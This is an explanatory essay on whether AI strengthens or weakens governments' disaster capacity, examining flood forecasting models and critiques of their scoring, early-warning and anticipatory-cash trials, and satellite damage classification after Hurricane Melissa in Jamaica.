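# Does AI strengthen or weaken governments' ability to prevent and respond to global catastrophes?

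## What must a government be able to do in a catastrophe, and where could AI change it?

Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast floods and storms, find destroyed buildings in satellite images, ration medical tests, screen claims for relief money and sort the large amounts of data a crisis produces. Some officials and researchers expect these tools to make states better at preventing and managing the worst disasters, while others expect states that rely on them to become more fragile, less expert and more dependent on suppliers. Most of the evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic and regional disasters.

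A global catastrophe, as Bostrom and Ćirković define it in *Global catastrophic risks*, is an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the world. In December 2022, the United States Congress added a similar definition to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covering events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization". Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Congress used a separate term, existential risk, for outcomes that end in human extinction.

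A global catastrophe gives a government more to do than usual while also disrupting its own offices, staff and suppliers. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) lists ten traits of hazards that can grow into global catastrophes, including rapid knock-on effects across countries and sectors, the erosion of trust and cooperation, and a tendency to bypass existing response and recovery arrangements.

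### The power to command and the power to carry out

State capacity is a government's ability to achieve what it sets out to do. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, defines it almost as plainly, as the ability to achieve policy goals, and describes American politicians who pass laws and then find the rudder loose from the helm. (Pahlka's explanation for this is largely about rules that harden as they pass down a bureaucracy.)

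*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed if the person is at hand, but has difficulty reaching subjects who are out of sight.

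The two powers vary independently. Roman emperors had almost unlimited authority but little reach. Leaders of modern democracies have less authority and more reach. They cannot seize a citizen's house on a whim, but they can tax nearly every wage at source. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had much of both powers, yet in Mann's judgement neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. The distinction matters in emergencies because a cabinet can, in an afternoon, give itself the authority to order an evacuation, but the buses, address lists, trained staff and public cooperation needed to empty a city take years to build.

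AI mainly affects infrastructural power. Mann traced the growth of that power to techniques such as literacy, coinage, standard weights and faster communication, and AI would be another. Two of his cautions also apply to AI. First, these techniques don't belong to the state, and companies and other groups gain from them too, so a new one does not by itself shift the balance between government and society. Second, the further a state's reach extends, the more likely it is to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal groups. The second caution matters more in war, when, according to *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on these concepts, infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, although it also gives firms and civic groups ways to contest what the state is doing.

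These abilities are hard to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) distinguishes coping capacity, the means to respond and recover right after a shock, from adaptive capacity, the longer-term policies that reduce or prepare for the risk. It also suggests tax revenue as a share of GDP, control of territory and the impartiality of public services as indicators of state capacity. National indicators like these describe a state as a whole, so they cannot show whether a new flood model helped. Evidence on AI therefore has to come from individual tasks and tools.

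### Four technologies under one name

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the American market by the research organisation RAND, sorts AI into eight overlapping subfields and notes that people often use the subfields' names interchangeably with "AI". Four kinds of technology matter most for what follows, and they fail in different ways.

A prediction model uses machine learning, meaning it learns from past examples, to estimate something about a new case, such as tomorrow's river level or the chance that a traveller is infected. In older models, a person chooses which measurements the program uses. Neural networks, made of layers of simple connected calculations, derive useful features from the data automatically. Both kinds make larger and less predictable errors when new cases differ from the past examples, a problem known as distribution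 shift.

An image classifier attaches a label, such as "flooded" or "destroyed", to a picture or part of one. It is usually a neural network too, and it has the same weakness. Cloud, an odd camera angle or an unfamiliar style of roof can lead it to choose the wrong label.

A data platform is software that joins separate databases, such as hospital admissions, vaccine stocks and staff rosters, so officials can search and analyse them together. It may contain no AI, though AI tools often run on top of it. Its errors come from the underlying records and from how engineers match them.

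Large language models (LLMs) learn from text and can write, summarise, translate and answer questions. When connected to other software, they can also carry out tasks as agents. Their false statements can be as fluent as their true ones, which makes errors easy to miss. A storm model's success is therefore very little evidence that a chatbot will send evacuees to the right shelter.

### One cyclone, six tasks

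When a cyclone heads for a crowded coast, the government has to forecast it, detect the damage, decide on a response, deliver help, oversee the recovery and learn from the result. These tasks overlap, and no single office performs them all. Jensen and colleagues divide American emergency management into 45 areas of work. They stress that hospitals, schools, utilities, public works departments and voluntary groups do much of this work, while emergency managers connect these organizations.

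A government must first be able to forecast a hazard. An AI model that has learned from decades of weather records can run with a fraction of the computing power that a traditional physical simulation needs. If it is also accurate, it may add lead time between a warning and the event. Some systems estimate consequences too, such as which villages a flood will cut off. But past records offer the least guidance for an unprecedented storm. Models also need measurements, so a government that let its weather stations decay because the forecasts looked good would deprive its own system of data. *AI in Disaster Resilience*, a speech from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, says that spending on AI has to go with sustained spending on observation and human expertise.

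After a storm makes landfall, the government needs to know which districts are flooded and where people are trapped. Classifiers can work through thousands of aerial pictures overnight, and LLMs can sift emergency calls and social media posts. Both kinds of analysis are limited by gaps in the data people recorded. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that global population maps undercount rural people and that AI analysis does not necessarily correct this. Rescue planners may therefore overlook a village that is missing from the map.

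The website PreventionWeb describes disaster risk reduction as a problem of deciding when to act, where to act and how much to spend before losses become irreversible. Software can compare evacuating tonight with evacuating tomorrow faster than tired staff can. But officials may accept its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. A minister may also have to defend an order based on a score nobody can explain. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study that draws on workshops with American emergency managers, found that most of them were cautious about AI because of bias and opaque "black box" systems.

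Then warnings, boats, water and cash have to reach people. AI can translate alerts, plan routes and rank requests. It can also help find people whom alerts will miss. *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, presents a map of Liberia that combines mobile coverage, flood risk and an AI-generated population dataset. The map shows where people in danger cannot receive a phone alert, and someone still has to reach them another way. An agency may fail to act promptly on AI's results, even when they are correct. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose model correctly flagged fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting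 on the flags. Automation can do harm at this stage, because a faulty rule can turn away thousands of people before anyone notices.

Recovery takes months or years and depends on paperwork for claims, inspections, housing and contracts. AI can read documents, match claims to damage maps and find duplicates. It can also mistake an honest claim for fraud, which could keep money from a family that has lost its home.

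Last, the government should compare its forecasts and orders with what happened, and change its plans. LLMs make it practical to search years of logs and reports. But officials learn partly by doing the work, and if a machine does it for them, they may lose the skill to judge the machine or manage without it (deskilling). Similarly, if the only record of the damage is a classifier's own output, its mistakes pass into the data that engineers use to build the next classifier.

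Research and commercial products are spread unevenly over these tasks. Of the 324 papers on AI and early warning that Tiggeloven and colleagues reviewed, 55% were about understanding risks, 38% about monitoring and forecasting, 6% about communicating warnings and 1% about preparing to respond. By contrast, Jensen and colleagues at RAND found 1,179 relevant products on the market, 53% of them for response, 36% for recovery and 12% for preparedness. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the RAND team counts damage assessment as response. The team did not test how well the products perform, so the large number of response tools is not evidence that they work.

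### How to count a system's errors

Testing a system that raises alarms requires two numbers at least. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm:

Precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Recall = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + missed cases)

Engineers can usually raise one at the expense of the other. A more sensitive setting catches more real cases and produces more false alarms. The F1 score combines the two into their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect):

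F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A program with perfect recall and 1% precision has an ordinary average of about 0.5 but an F1 of 0.02.

Suppose a classifier examines pictures of buildings taken after the cyclone and raises an alarm for each building it labels destroyed. It catches 90% of the destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 5% of those still standing. The table shows its results for the worst-hit town and for the whole country. All the numbers are invented.

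| | Worst-hit town | Whole country |
|---|---:|---:|
| All buildings | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Alarm, building destroyed (true alarm) | 180 | 90,000 |
| No alarm, building destroyed (missed case) | 20 | 10,000 |
| Alarm, building standing (false alarm) | 40 | 495,000 |
| No alarm, building standing | 760 | 9,405,000 |

In the town, 180 of 220 alarms are right, so precision is 82% and F1 is 0.86. Across the country, 90,000 alarms are right and 495,000 are wrong, so precision drops to 15% and F1 to 0.26, although the program is the same and its recall is still 90%. Precision drops because the base rate, here the share of all buildings that the cyclone destroyed, is 20% in the town but only 1% nationally. With so many intact buildings nationally, the 5% that the program wrongly flags far outnumber the destroyed buildings it finds.

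Overall accuracy does not show what share of the alarms are false. The classifier labels 95% of the country's buildings correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would label about 99% correctly. The share of false alarms grows as collapsed buildings get rarer. If one building in 10,000 had collapsed, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be right.

Having analysts re-examine the 585,000 flagged buildings would help. If they had the same error rates as the classifier but made mistakes independently of it, they would confirm 81,000 buildings correctly and 24,750 wrongly. Precision would rise to 77%, but the second check would miss another 9,000 buildings and take a great deal of staff time. The gain would be smaller if the analysts tended to misread the same pictures as the classifier or simply trusted it.

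Whether a score is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which governments rarely should. A false mark on a damage map may waste a few seconds of an analyst's time, whereas a missed collapsed building may leave someone under the rubble. When a fraud alarm automatically stops a relief payment, the harm comes from false positives, which withhold money from people entitled to it.

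### Two opposing theses

Supporters argue that AI can strengthen governments by stretching limited staff and money. Jensen and colleagues report that the demands on American emergency managers are outgrowing both. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) expects AI to improve the synthesis of information, planning, communication and decisions, and to cut administrative work so that staff can spend more time on what only people can do. Pahlka adds that official guidance addresses the risks of using AI but rarely the risk of not using it, which is that government falls further behind the private sector. Supporters also set conditions. The UN's disaster-risk office, UNDRR, describes AI as an enabling technology that still depends on strong institutions and human expertise. The WMO wants AI to support national weather services without replacing them, because people trust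 warnings from public bodies that are accountable to them.

On the opposing view, AI can leave a society more exposed even where individual tools work. In *Near-term Artificial Intelligence as an Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI well short of human-level generality could be a risk factor, meaning that it could make an existential catastrophe more likely or reduce the ability to respond to one. They examine two routes, power relationships and access to information. Bullock and colleagues consider much more capable systems, able to match skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. They warn that such systems might produce a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls its citizens, or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its legitimacy while private actors gained the same abilities.

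The two sides can judge the same tool by different criteria. The first would count a damage map that arrives two days sooner as a clear gain. The second would also consider who controls the software and whether anyone in the ministry could still make a map without it.

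## Do AI forecasts give governments earlier warning of floods and storms?

A flood warning starts with a forecast of how much water a river will carry over the next few days. Hydrologists traditionally make that forecast by simulating how rain runs off the land, adjusting the simulation to each river with years of gauge measurements. Only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a gauge, and rich countries have much longer records than poor ones, so many governments with dangerous rivers have no reliable local forecast.

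AI can help forecast floods on rivers that lack flow records. A machine learning model can learn how rain becomes river flow from measured rivers, and engineers can then apply it to unmeasured ones. Google runs such a system globally and publishes the forecasts on a free website, Flood Hub. By November 2024, the site covered 700 million people in more than 100 countries, according to Cohen (2024), in *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*.

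### Forecasting a river that nobody measures

*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, by Cohen, Amira and colleagues, describes the current version of Google's model. For each river basin (the land that drains to a given point), engineers give the model 92 fixed attributes, such as slope, soil, forest cover, lakes and population density. They also supply daily rainfall, temperature, snow and other weather data from satellites, rain gauges and forecasts.

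A recurrent neural network then works through the past 365 days of weather one day at a time, updating an internal memory that can come to represent water stored as snow or in the soil. It continues through seven days of forecast weather and produces a range of likely river flows for each of those days. During training, the program compares these flows with gauge measurements and adjusts the network to reduce the errors. One network learns from all the gauged rivers, so it can pick up general patterns, such as how quickly steep, bare land sheds rain. Engineers then need only the attributes and weather of an unmeasured river to forecast its flow.

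A predicted flow triggers a flood alarm when it crosses a threshold. Hydrologists usually express the threshold as a return period, the average interval between floods of a given size. A five-year flood has a 20% chance of happening in any year, and a 100-year flood has a 1% chance.

Google's researchers published the first global results in 2024. They trained the model on records from 5,680 gauges and tested it on rivers and years excluded from training. They compared it with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a physical simulation run by the European Union's Copernicus emergency service. Google's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. The test favoured GloFAS in one respect, because its engineers had already tuned it to some of the test rivers.

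The AI model's average F1 score for five-year floods ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. It did better than the existing global system in most places, but it still missed many floods and raised many false alarms.

### A stricter test

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the 2024 results using Google's published code and data. They first examined Google's definition of a correct alarm, which counted a hit if the predicted flow and the measured flow each crossed their own threshold within two days of each other. Google's method set the threshold for predictions from the model's simulated history and the threshold for measured flow from the river's gauge.

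Suppose a river's true ten-year flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second, but the model underestimates flows, so the ten-year flood in its simulated history is only 700. If the river rises to 1,050 and the model predicts 750, this counts as a hit under Google's rule, because each figure is above its own threshold. Li and colleagues would count it as a miss, because 750 is well below the true ten-year flood of 1,000. A correct prediction can also count as a false alarm under Google's rule. If the river rises to 900 and the model predicts 900, the prediction is above the model's threshold of 700, but the river is below its threshold of 1,000.

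Scores generally fell when Li and colleagues took the threshold from observed flow alone. They then required the predicted and measured floods to fall on the same day. Even with Google's separate thresholds, this requirement lowered the median F1 for five-year floods from about 0.42 to under 0.20.

Google had reported results only for floods with return periods of up to ten years, so Li and colleagues also examined rarer ones. Only about 260 of the 5,065 basins in their data had experienced a 100-year flood, too few to score each basin separately, so they pooled the floods from all the basins. The table gives their results for same-day estimates, where "stricter rules" means observed thresholds and same-day timing.

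| Return period | Recall, Google's rules | Precision, Google's rules | Recall, stricter rules | Precision, stricter rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 years | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50 years | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 100 years | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Under the stricter rules, the pooled F1 score for 100-year floods is below 0.02. The results under Google's own rules are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on any of the disputed changes. Under those rules, the model still missed 86% of 100-year floods, and 83% of its alarms for them were false, which gives an F1 of about 0.15. The scores are low partly because such floods are rare.

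Li and colleagues tested only same-day estimates, and they expect forecasts for later days to do worse. Google's AI model still outperformed GloFAS, whose scores also fell in the re-evaluation, but the results suggest that neither system is good at identifying extreme floods. Li and colleagues add that many countries have models tuned to their own rivers, which often outperform global ones. For those countries, the AI model's lead over GloFAS is a weak reason to switch.

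Li and colleagues acknowledge a reasonable defence of separate thresholds, which is that hydrologists sometimes use them to correct for bias. A model whose flow estimates are always 30% too low can still distinguish unusual flows from ordinary ones. Forecasters who know about the bias can issue a warning when the model reaches its own ten-year level, even if the flow it predicts is too low. On an ungauged river, they have no observed threshold to use anyway. Li and colleagues reply that the test should show whether real floods occurred as predicted, and that there is little reason to trust a model on ungauged rivers if it fails on gauged ones. Separate thresholds seem fair for judging a simple alert, but less suitable for judging whether officials can rely on a forecast of how high the water will rise.

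The same-day rule is easier to dispute. It can count a flood predicted one day early as both a false alarm and a miss, even though that warning would be useful to a family deciding when to move its cattle. Google's two-day window is too lenient, because an estimate two days late, which leaves no time to prepare, gets the same credit as an early one. A better test for warnings would penalize late alarms more than early ones.

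The failure on 100-year floods may not delay warnings, because many emergency plans take effect at a lower flood level. However, Li and colleagues point out that Zambia's plan uses a 20-year threshold, and that officials need to know a flood's size to decide whom to evacuate first and which infrastructure to protect. Poor results on the rarest floods also suggest that AI may struggle to forecast other catastrophes with few precedents.

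Google's team commented on a draft by Li and colleagues, who thank the team for helping to make the paper more balanced. The team's next paper used a different measure of success and did not report scores for floods of a given return period.

### Six more days, or one

That paper, which Cohen, Amira and colleagues posted in April 2026, compares version 2 of the model with version 1 across 1,223 basins. Its main measure is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which compares the model's errors with those of someone who simply predicts the river's average flow every day:

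NSE = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences between measured flow and its average)

A perfect model scores 1. A model no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

In basins whose past measurements were part of the training data, version 2's forecasts six days ahead were statistically no worse than version 1's same-day estimates. In basins whose measurements the engineers withheld, this was true of forecasts one day ahead. Cohen and colleagues say this extends the "reliable predictive horizon", but the comparison is with an older Google model's estimates, which had errors of their own. They also tested for a decline in accuracy, and failing to find one is weaker evidence than showing that the two are equally accurate.

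At a seven-day lead time, version 2 had a median NSE of 0.64 in gauged basins and 0.48 in ungauged ones, where version 1 scored 0.37. The new version therefore improves forecasts in ungauged basins, but it extended lead time more in gauged ones.

Most of the improvement on ungauged rivers came from better weather forecasts. Adding GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, raised scores in ungauged basins, and it helped more the further ahead the forecast looked. Google had also increased the number of training gauges from 5,680 to nearly 16,000 and redesigned the network, but these changes together did not improve scores in those basins.

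In the public discussion of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), reviewer Dai Yamazaki asked whether some basins had been ungauged for version 1 but gauged for version 2. If so, part of the six-day gain may come from adding local records rather than from a better model. Another reviewer, Wenzhong Li, noted that Google had also tested the two versions differently on ungauged rivers. Google rotated version 1 through ten groups of withheld rivers but tested version 2 on a single group.

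Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists at BOKU University in Vienna, objected that the paper did not score flood peaks, false alarms or missed floods. NSE covers every day in the record, and most days have no flood, so a model can score well and still underestimate the peak. This matters here because GraphCast's forecasts tend to smooth out extremes, and Cohen and colleagues themselves found that adding GraphCast made predicted flows less variable. Konold and Schulz also cited research showing that this type of neural network can have an upper limit on its predictions that is below the largest flow in its training data, which could explain poor results on record floods.

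Governments have some choice of models besides Google's. *AIFL* (2026) presents an independent global model and compares it with Google's at 1,218 stations. Google's had the higher median NSE, 0.62 against 0.52, but the newer model did better at 43% of the stations, so a ministry would do well to test both on its own rivers before choosing. *Hapi* (2026), which covers the United States, includes scores for floods up to the 100-year level, but its developers calculated them by treating GloFAS's reconstruction of past flows as the truth. They also checked the model against 3,881 real gauges, where it still outperformed GloFAS, although the results varied widely between gauges.

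AI flood forecasts still depend on river measurements. In *The Effect of Geographical Bias in Streamflow Gauge Distribution*, Nearing, Gauch and Rothenberg (2026) estimate that gauges in every watershed would raise the NSE of leading global models, a measure of how closely predicted flow matches observed flow, by about 20%, with the largest gains in Africa. They also found that a basin's dryness affects accuracy more than whether it has a gauge, because rivers in dry places rise and fall abruptly. Some rivers would therefore remain hard to predict even with gauges.

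Measurements are also needed to check forecasts. Where there is no gauge, Google's engineers look for flooding in satellite radar images taken when the model put the river's flow above its ten-year level. The satellite passes only once every 12 days and misses many floods, so the engineers also accept a location if a similar one nearby has passed the check. Google offers experts forecasts for almost 250,000 further points, including "virtual gauges" whose quality it has not verified. Cohen suggests that governments and charities could use these where they have no other data. These forecasts may be better than nothing, but officials have no local record to show how often they are wrong.

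### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters depend less on local gauges than flood forecasters do, because they can follow storms by satellite wherever they form. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind gave the center access to its cyclone model that month and said the model could forecast storms up to 15 days ahead.

A longer-range forecast gives earlier warning only if it is accurate enough to justify ordering an evacuation. For a city that needs two or three days to evacuate, an extra day's notice at the same accuracy could be very valuable. The center's human forecasters still decide the official forecast, so its quality also depends on governments keeping enough of them.

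### From the forecast to the household

A better forecast is of little use to people who never receive it. Jagnani and Pande (2019) registered a randomised trial, *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, in Bihar, India's most flood-prone state. It covers 319 panchayats, local governments that typically include two to five villages. Google sends flood alerts to Android phones in all of them. In 160, chosen at random, trained volunteers also spread the alerts by loudspeaker, phone and door-to-door visits.

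In a 2022 survey of 634 households, those in places with volunteers were 27% more likely to receive any alert and 46.5% more likely to receive one before the water arrived. They received 2.37 more alerts on average over the season, an increase of 290%, which implies that households without volunteers averaged fewer than one. These results are reported in J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*, a summary from a research network that runs such trials. In an earlier survey of flooded villages in Bihar, only about one in five respondents used a smartphone.

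The warnings also appear to have changed some people's behavior. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports an early result from inland areas, where households in the volunteer group were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood. Both groups had access to Google's forecasts, though, so the trial measures the value of the volunteers, not of the AI. J-PAL lists the final results as forthcoming, and it is still unclear whether the alerts reduced losses, illness or deaths.

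Phones are only part of the problem. In *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*, Jagnani and Pande also point to low literacy, weak trust and limited state capacity. They write that Bihar has lacked the technical and logistical means to warn people effectively and help them move. Jogender Yadav, a farmer they interviewed, received no warning of a flood in 2022. Yadav got the family's cattle onto a government barge, but the flood destroyed the whole crop.

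People may also lack the money to act on a warning they understand. Some aid agencies therefore pay households when a forecast crosses an agreed level, before the worst of the flood. In *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) studied one such scheme in Bangladesh. In July 2020, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) sent poor households along the Jamuna River enough cash for about two weeks of food.

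The scheme had two triggers. On 4 July, ten-day forecasts gave a more than 50% chance of a five-year flood, and WFP began phoning households to check their details. On 11 July, a five-day forecast predicted the river would rise at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, which released the money. More than half of the recipients had received it by 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the main gauge. In the previous year's flood, comparable aid had arrived 100 days after the peak.

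Three months later, children in households that received cash were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a second survey, recipients were 62% less likely to recall going a full day without eating during the flood. They were also more likely to have evacuated relatives and livestock. The researchers could not assign the payments at random, so they compared recipients with households on the same aid lists that had no working account with bKash, the mobile payment company WFP used. The two groups were similar on most characteristics the researchers could check, but they may have differed in wealth or other ways. The payment may have helped partly by acting as a flood warning.

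The payment system left many people out. WFP aimed to help 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by phone, but paid only 23,434. Short of time, it had hired only one payment company and had to exclude people whose accounts were inactive, blocked or wrongly recorded. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped those households, but contracts with more companies before the flood season might have.

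AI also contributed little to the scheme's success. GloFAS and Bangladesh's national flood centre supplied the forecasts. The Financial Protection Forum (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a later programme, in which GloFAS forecasts prompt preparations ten days ahead and the national centre's forecasts trigger payment five days ahead. The Bangladesh evidence suggests that a few days' notice is valuable. If AI can provide that notice on rivers with no good forecast, similar schemes could work in more places. The five-year-flood trigger is encouraging, since Google's model does much better on floods of that size than on 100-year floods.

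Randomised trials give firmer evidence on the timing of aid. Christian, Dunsch and Heirman (2025) found that in Bangladesh and Nepal, cash paid within days of a flood improved food security and psychological well-being more than the same amount paid months later. This supports paying quickly, but a government with good records and a working payment system could do that without a forecast. A 2024 WFP programme in Bangladesh was designed to separate the effect of acting on a forecast from the effect of paying quickly. It reached almost 90,000 households at least a day before the flood. For the evaluation, WFP randomly assigned villages to receive US$43 per household two days before the flood, about three weeks after the peak, or later still.

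In northeast Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, also compared giving households cash before a flood with giving it afterwards. IRC's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) reports that households with early cash took more steps to prepare, invested more in productive assets and relied less on harmful ways of coping. But the comparison group had only a few weeks to use its money before the final survey in December, which weakens the comparison. IRC's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* explains that the later payment arrived in early November 2022, about two months behind schedule, because the flood season was long and some areas were hard to reach.

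Such delays are common in disaster aid. The charity GiveDirectly, which has sent cash days before predicted floods in Mozambique, says that aid often takes months, and can take up to a year, partly because governments and agencies lack money and staff. IRC estimates that donors arrange less than 1% of overseas development aid before predictable disasters. Extending a forecast from five days to seven will make little difference where officials still have to find the money, draw up a list of recipients and agree on who can order the payment.

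## Can AI tell responders what has been destroyed?

Inspectors judge a damaged house best by walking through it, but fallen trees and flooded roads may keep them away for weeks after a storm. Satellites and drones can photograph the same houses within days. Some governments and aid agencies use AI to grade the damage in these pictures.

Hurricane Melissa was a hard test for these tools. It struck western Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of about 185 miles per hour, making it the most powerful storm on record to hit the island. Several organisations published damage estimates within days. Government inspectors later assessed more than 100,000 households, so the estimates can be compared with a count made on the ground.

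### From two pictures to a damage grade

A damage classifier usually works from pictures taken before and after the disaster. One program outlines each building, and a second uses the part of the pictures inside each outline to give the building a damage score or grade.

Many classifiers use the Joint Damage Scale, which has four grades: "no damage", "minor damage", "major damage" and "destroyed". A building with minor damage may have missing roof tiles or some water around it. Major damage includes a partly collapsed wall or roof, and a destroyed building has collapsed completely or disappeared. Engineers train classifiers on buildings that people have already graded, often using xBD, a set of satellite images covering 850,736 buildings.

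In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) identified 11 datasets for training damage classifiers, including xBD, and found that every grade came from someone looking at an overhead image, not from an inspector's visit. A classifier trained on these grades learns to imitate the people who assigned them. If an analyst grades a flooded house as undamaged because its roof is intact, the classifier will tend to do the same.

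Damage is also easier to detect in a sharper picture. Each pixel in a good satellite image covers about 30 centimetres, so a house ten metres wide is about 33 pixels across and a missing roof tile may be a single pixel. A drone picture of the same house can have ten times as many pixels in each direction.

### The UN's tool in Jamaica

UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, began using a building-damage classifier in its operations in late 2025. UN Global Pulse, the UN office that leads the project, developed it with Google Research. An analyst uploads satellite images and marks the area to assess. One Google model then outlines the buildings, and another scores the damage. The analyst can also grade a sample of local buildings by hand and use those grades to retrain the model for that disaster. After Hurricane Melissa, the tool scored over 385,000 buildings across 3,776 square kilometres of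 Jamaica, about a third of the country.

UN Global Pulse reports an r² (the square of the correlation) of 0.84 to 0.94 between the tool's results and maps that analysts made by hand. A high r² means that the tool and the analysts found damage in the same places, but they may not have found the same amount. If analysts counted 10, 20 and 30 damaged buildings in three districts and the tool counted 20, 40 and 60, r² would be a perfect 1. The comparison also left out most lighter damage, because the tool mainly detects severe damage and destruction.

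The larger problem is that the analysts also judged the damage from above, so comparing the tool's output with their maps can show whether it does an analyst's job, but not whether the analysts were right.

### The same houses from two heights

Manzini and colleagues tested how much a building's damage grade depends on whether it is graded from a drone or a satellite picture. They used 15,814 buildings that drones and satellites had photographed no more than five days apart after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. About 90% of the buildings were from Ian. The drone pictures already had grades. A group of 83 annotators graded the satellite pictures on the same scale without seeing the drone pictures, and reviewers then checked their work.

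The satellite and drone grades differed for at least 29% of the buildings. This figure is a minimum because many buildings appeared in several satellite images, and the researchers chose one whose grade matched the drone grade wherever possible. When they instead used the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone picture, the grades differed for 32% of the buildings.

Annotators generally graded damage as less severe when they used satellite images instead of drone images. They marked about a fifth more buildings as undamaged. When a building had major damage in the drone image, they were more than twice as likely to grade it minor or undamaged as to grade it major. They marked about the same number of buildings as destroyed with either kind of image.

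Manzini and colleagues argue that inconsistent labelling cannot explain the gap between drone and satellite grades, since different satellite images of the same building received different grades only 7.4% of the time. That figure may be too low, because reviewers looked at all the satellite images of a building together and could make the grades match. Even so, the gap is about four times as large.

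Drone pictures are sharper, so damage grades based on them may be more accurate. But the researchers had no inspectors' reports to check the grades against, and water damage inside a house may not be visible from above. Even if a classifier's grades matched those of satellite analysts perfectly, they could still differ from drone analysts' grades for 29% of buildings, and both sets could be wrong. The UN tool's high scores are good evidence that it saves analysts' labour, but much weaker evidence that its maps are accurate.

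Studies that directly compare AI's damage assessments with inspectors' are small. The largest that Manzini and colleagues found covers 830 buildings after a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023. Its researchers reduced all grades to "damaged" or "undamaged". The model's average precision, which combines its precision at different levels of recall, was 0.81 or 0.86, depending on which grades they counted as damaged. That is a good result for finding damage, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell a house that needs a tarpaulin from one that needs demolition.

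### One hurricane, many totals

Other organisations used different methods in Jamaica. The Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025) dataset drew on images from the satellite company Vantor and the US agency NOAA. Direct Relief, a medical charity, used Microsoft's tool to estimate damage around Black River, a coastal town near where the storm made landfall. ICEYE (2025), which operates radar satellites, combined its observations with machine learning to cover the whole island. The World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2025) estimated the cost of the damage instead of counting buildings.

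| Estimate | Area | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool, used by Direct Relief | Black River area | AI grading of visible roof damage | About 76% of structures damaged |
| ICEYE, first estimate | 428,000 buildings | Radar and machine learning | About 116,000 damaged (27%) |
| ICEYE, later estimate | 960,000 buildings | Radar and machine learning | About 191,000 damaged (20%) |
| World Bank | Whole country | Model of wind, flooding and building values | US$8.8 billion in damage |

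Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the areas they cover. Black River was among the places the storm hit hardest, so a large share of its buildings were damaged. The share of buildings that ICEYE found damaged fell from 27% to 20% as its coverage grew, probably because the later data included more places that the storm had largely spared.

Cameras can't photograph the ground through cloud. Direct Relief warned that its estimate was hard to confirm because it included cloud-covered areas, and thought the true figure was probably higher because the tool detects only visible roof damage. Radar works through cloud, so ICEYE could deliver its first maps on the day of landfall. The World Bank's team instead modelled the wind and flooding, estimated the losses for each type of construction, and checked the results against satellite maps, news reports and drone video. The team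 has low confidence in the model's results for any single building.

Estimates also define damage differently, so two different figures could both be right. Insurance Journal (2025) reported an analysis of satellite data that found severe damage to at least 40% of buildings and roads in the worst-hit areas. The World Food Programme, quoted by the World Bank, reported that more than three-quarters of buildings in the hardest-hit parishes had at least some damage.

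Officials can easily lose these distinctions when they repeat the numbers. ICEYE described the first 116,000 buildings it identified as damaged, and the prime minister used its data to prepare a presentation to parliament. The World Bank lists an early government figure of over 116,000 buildings that were severely damaged or had lost their roofs. Both figures probably come from the same radar data. If so, the description of the damage became more severe as the figure was repeated.

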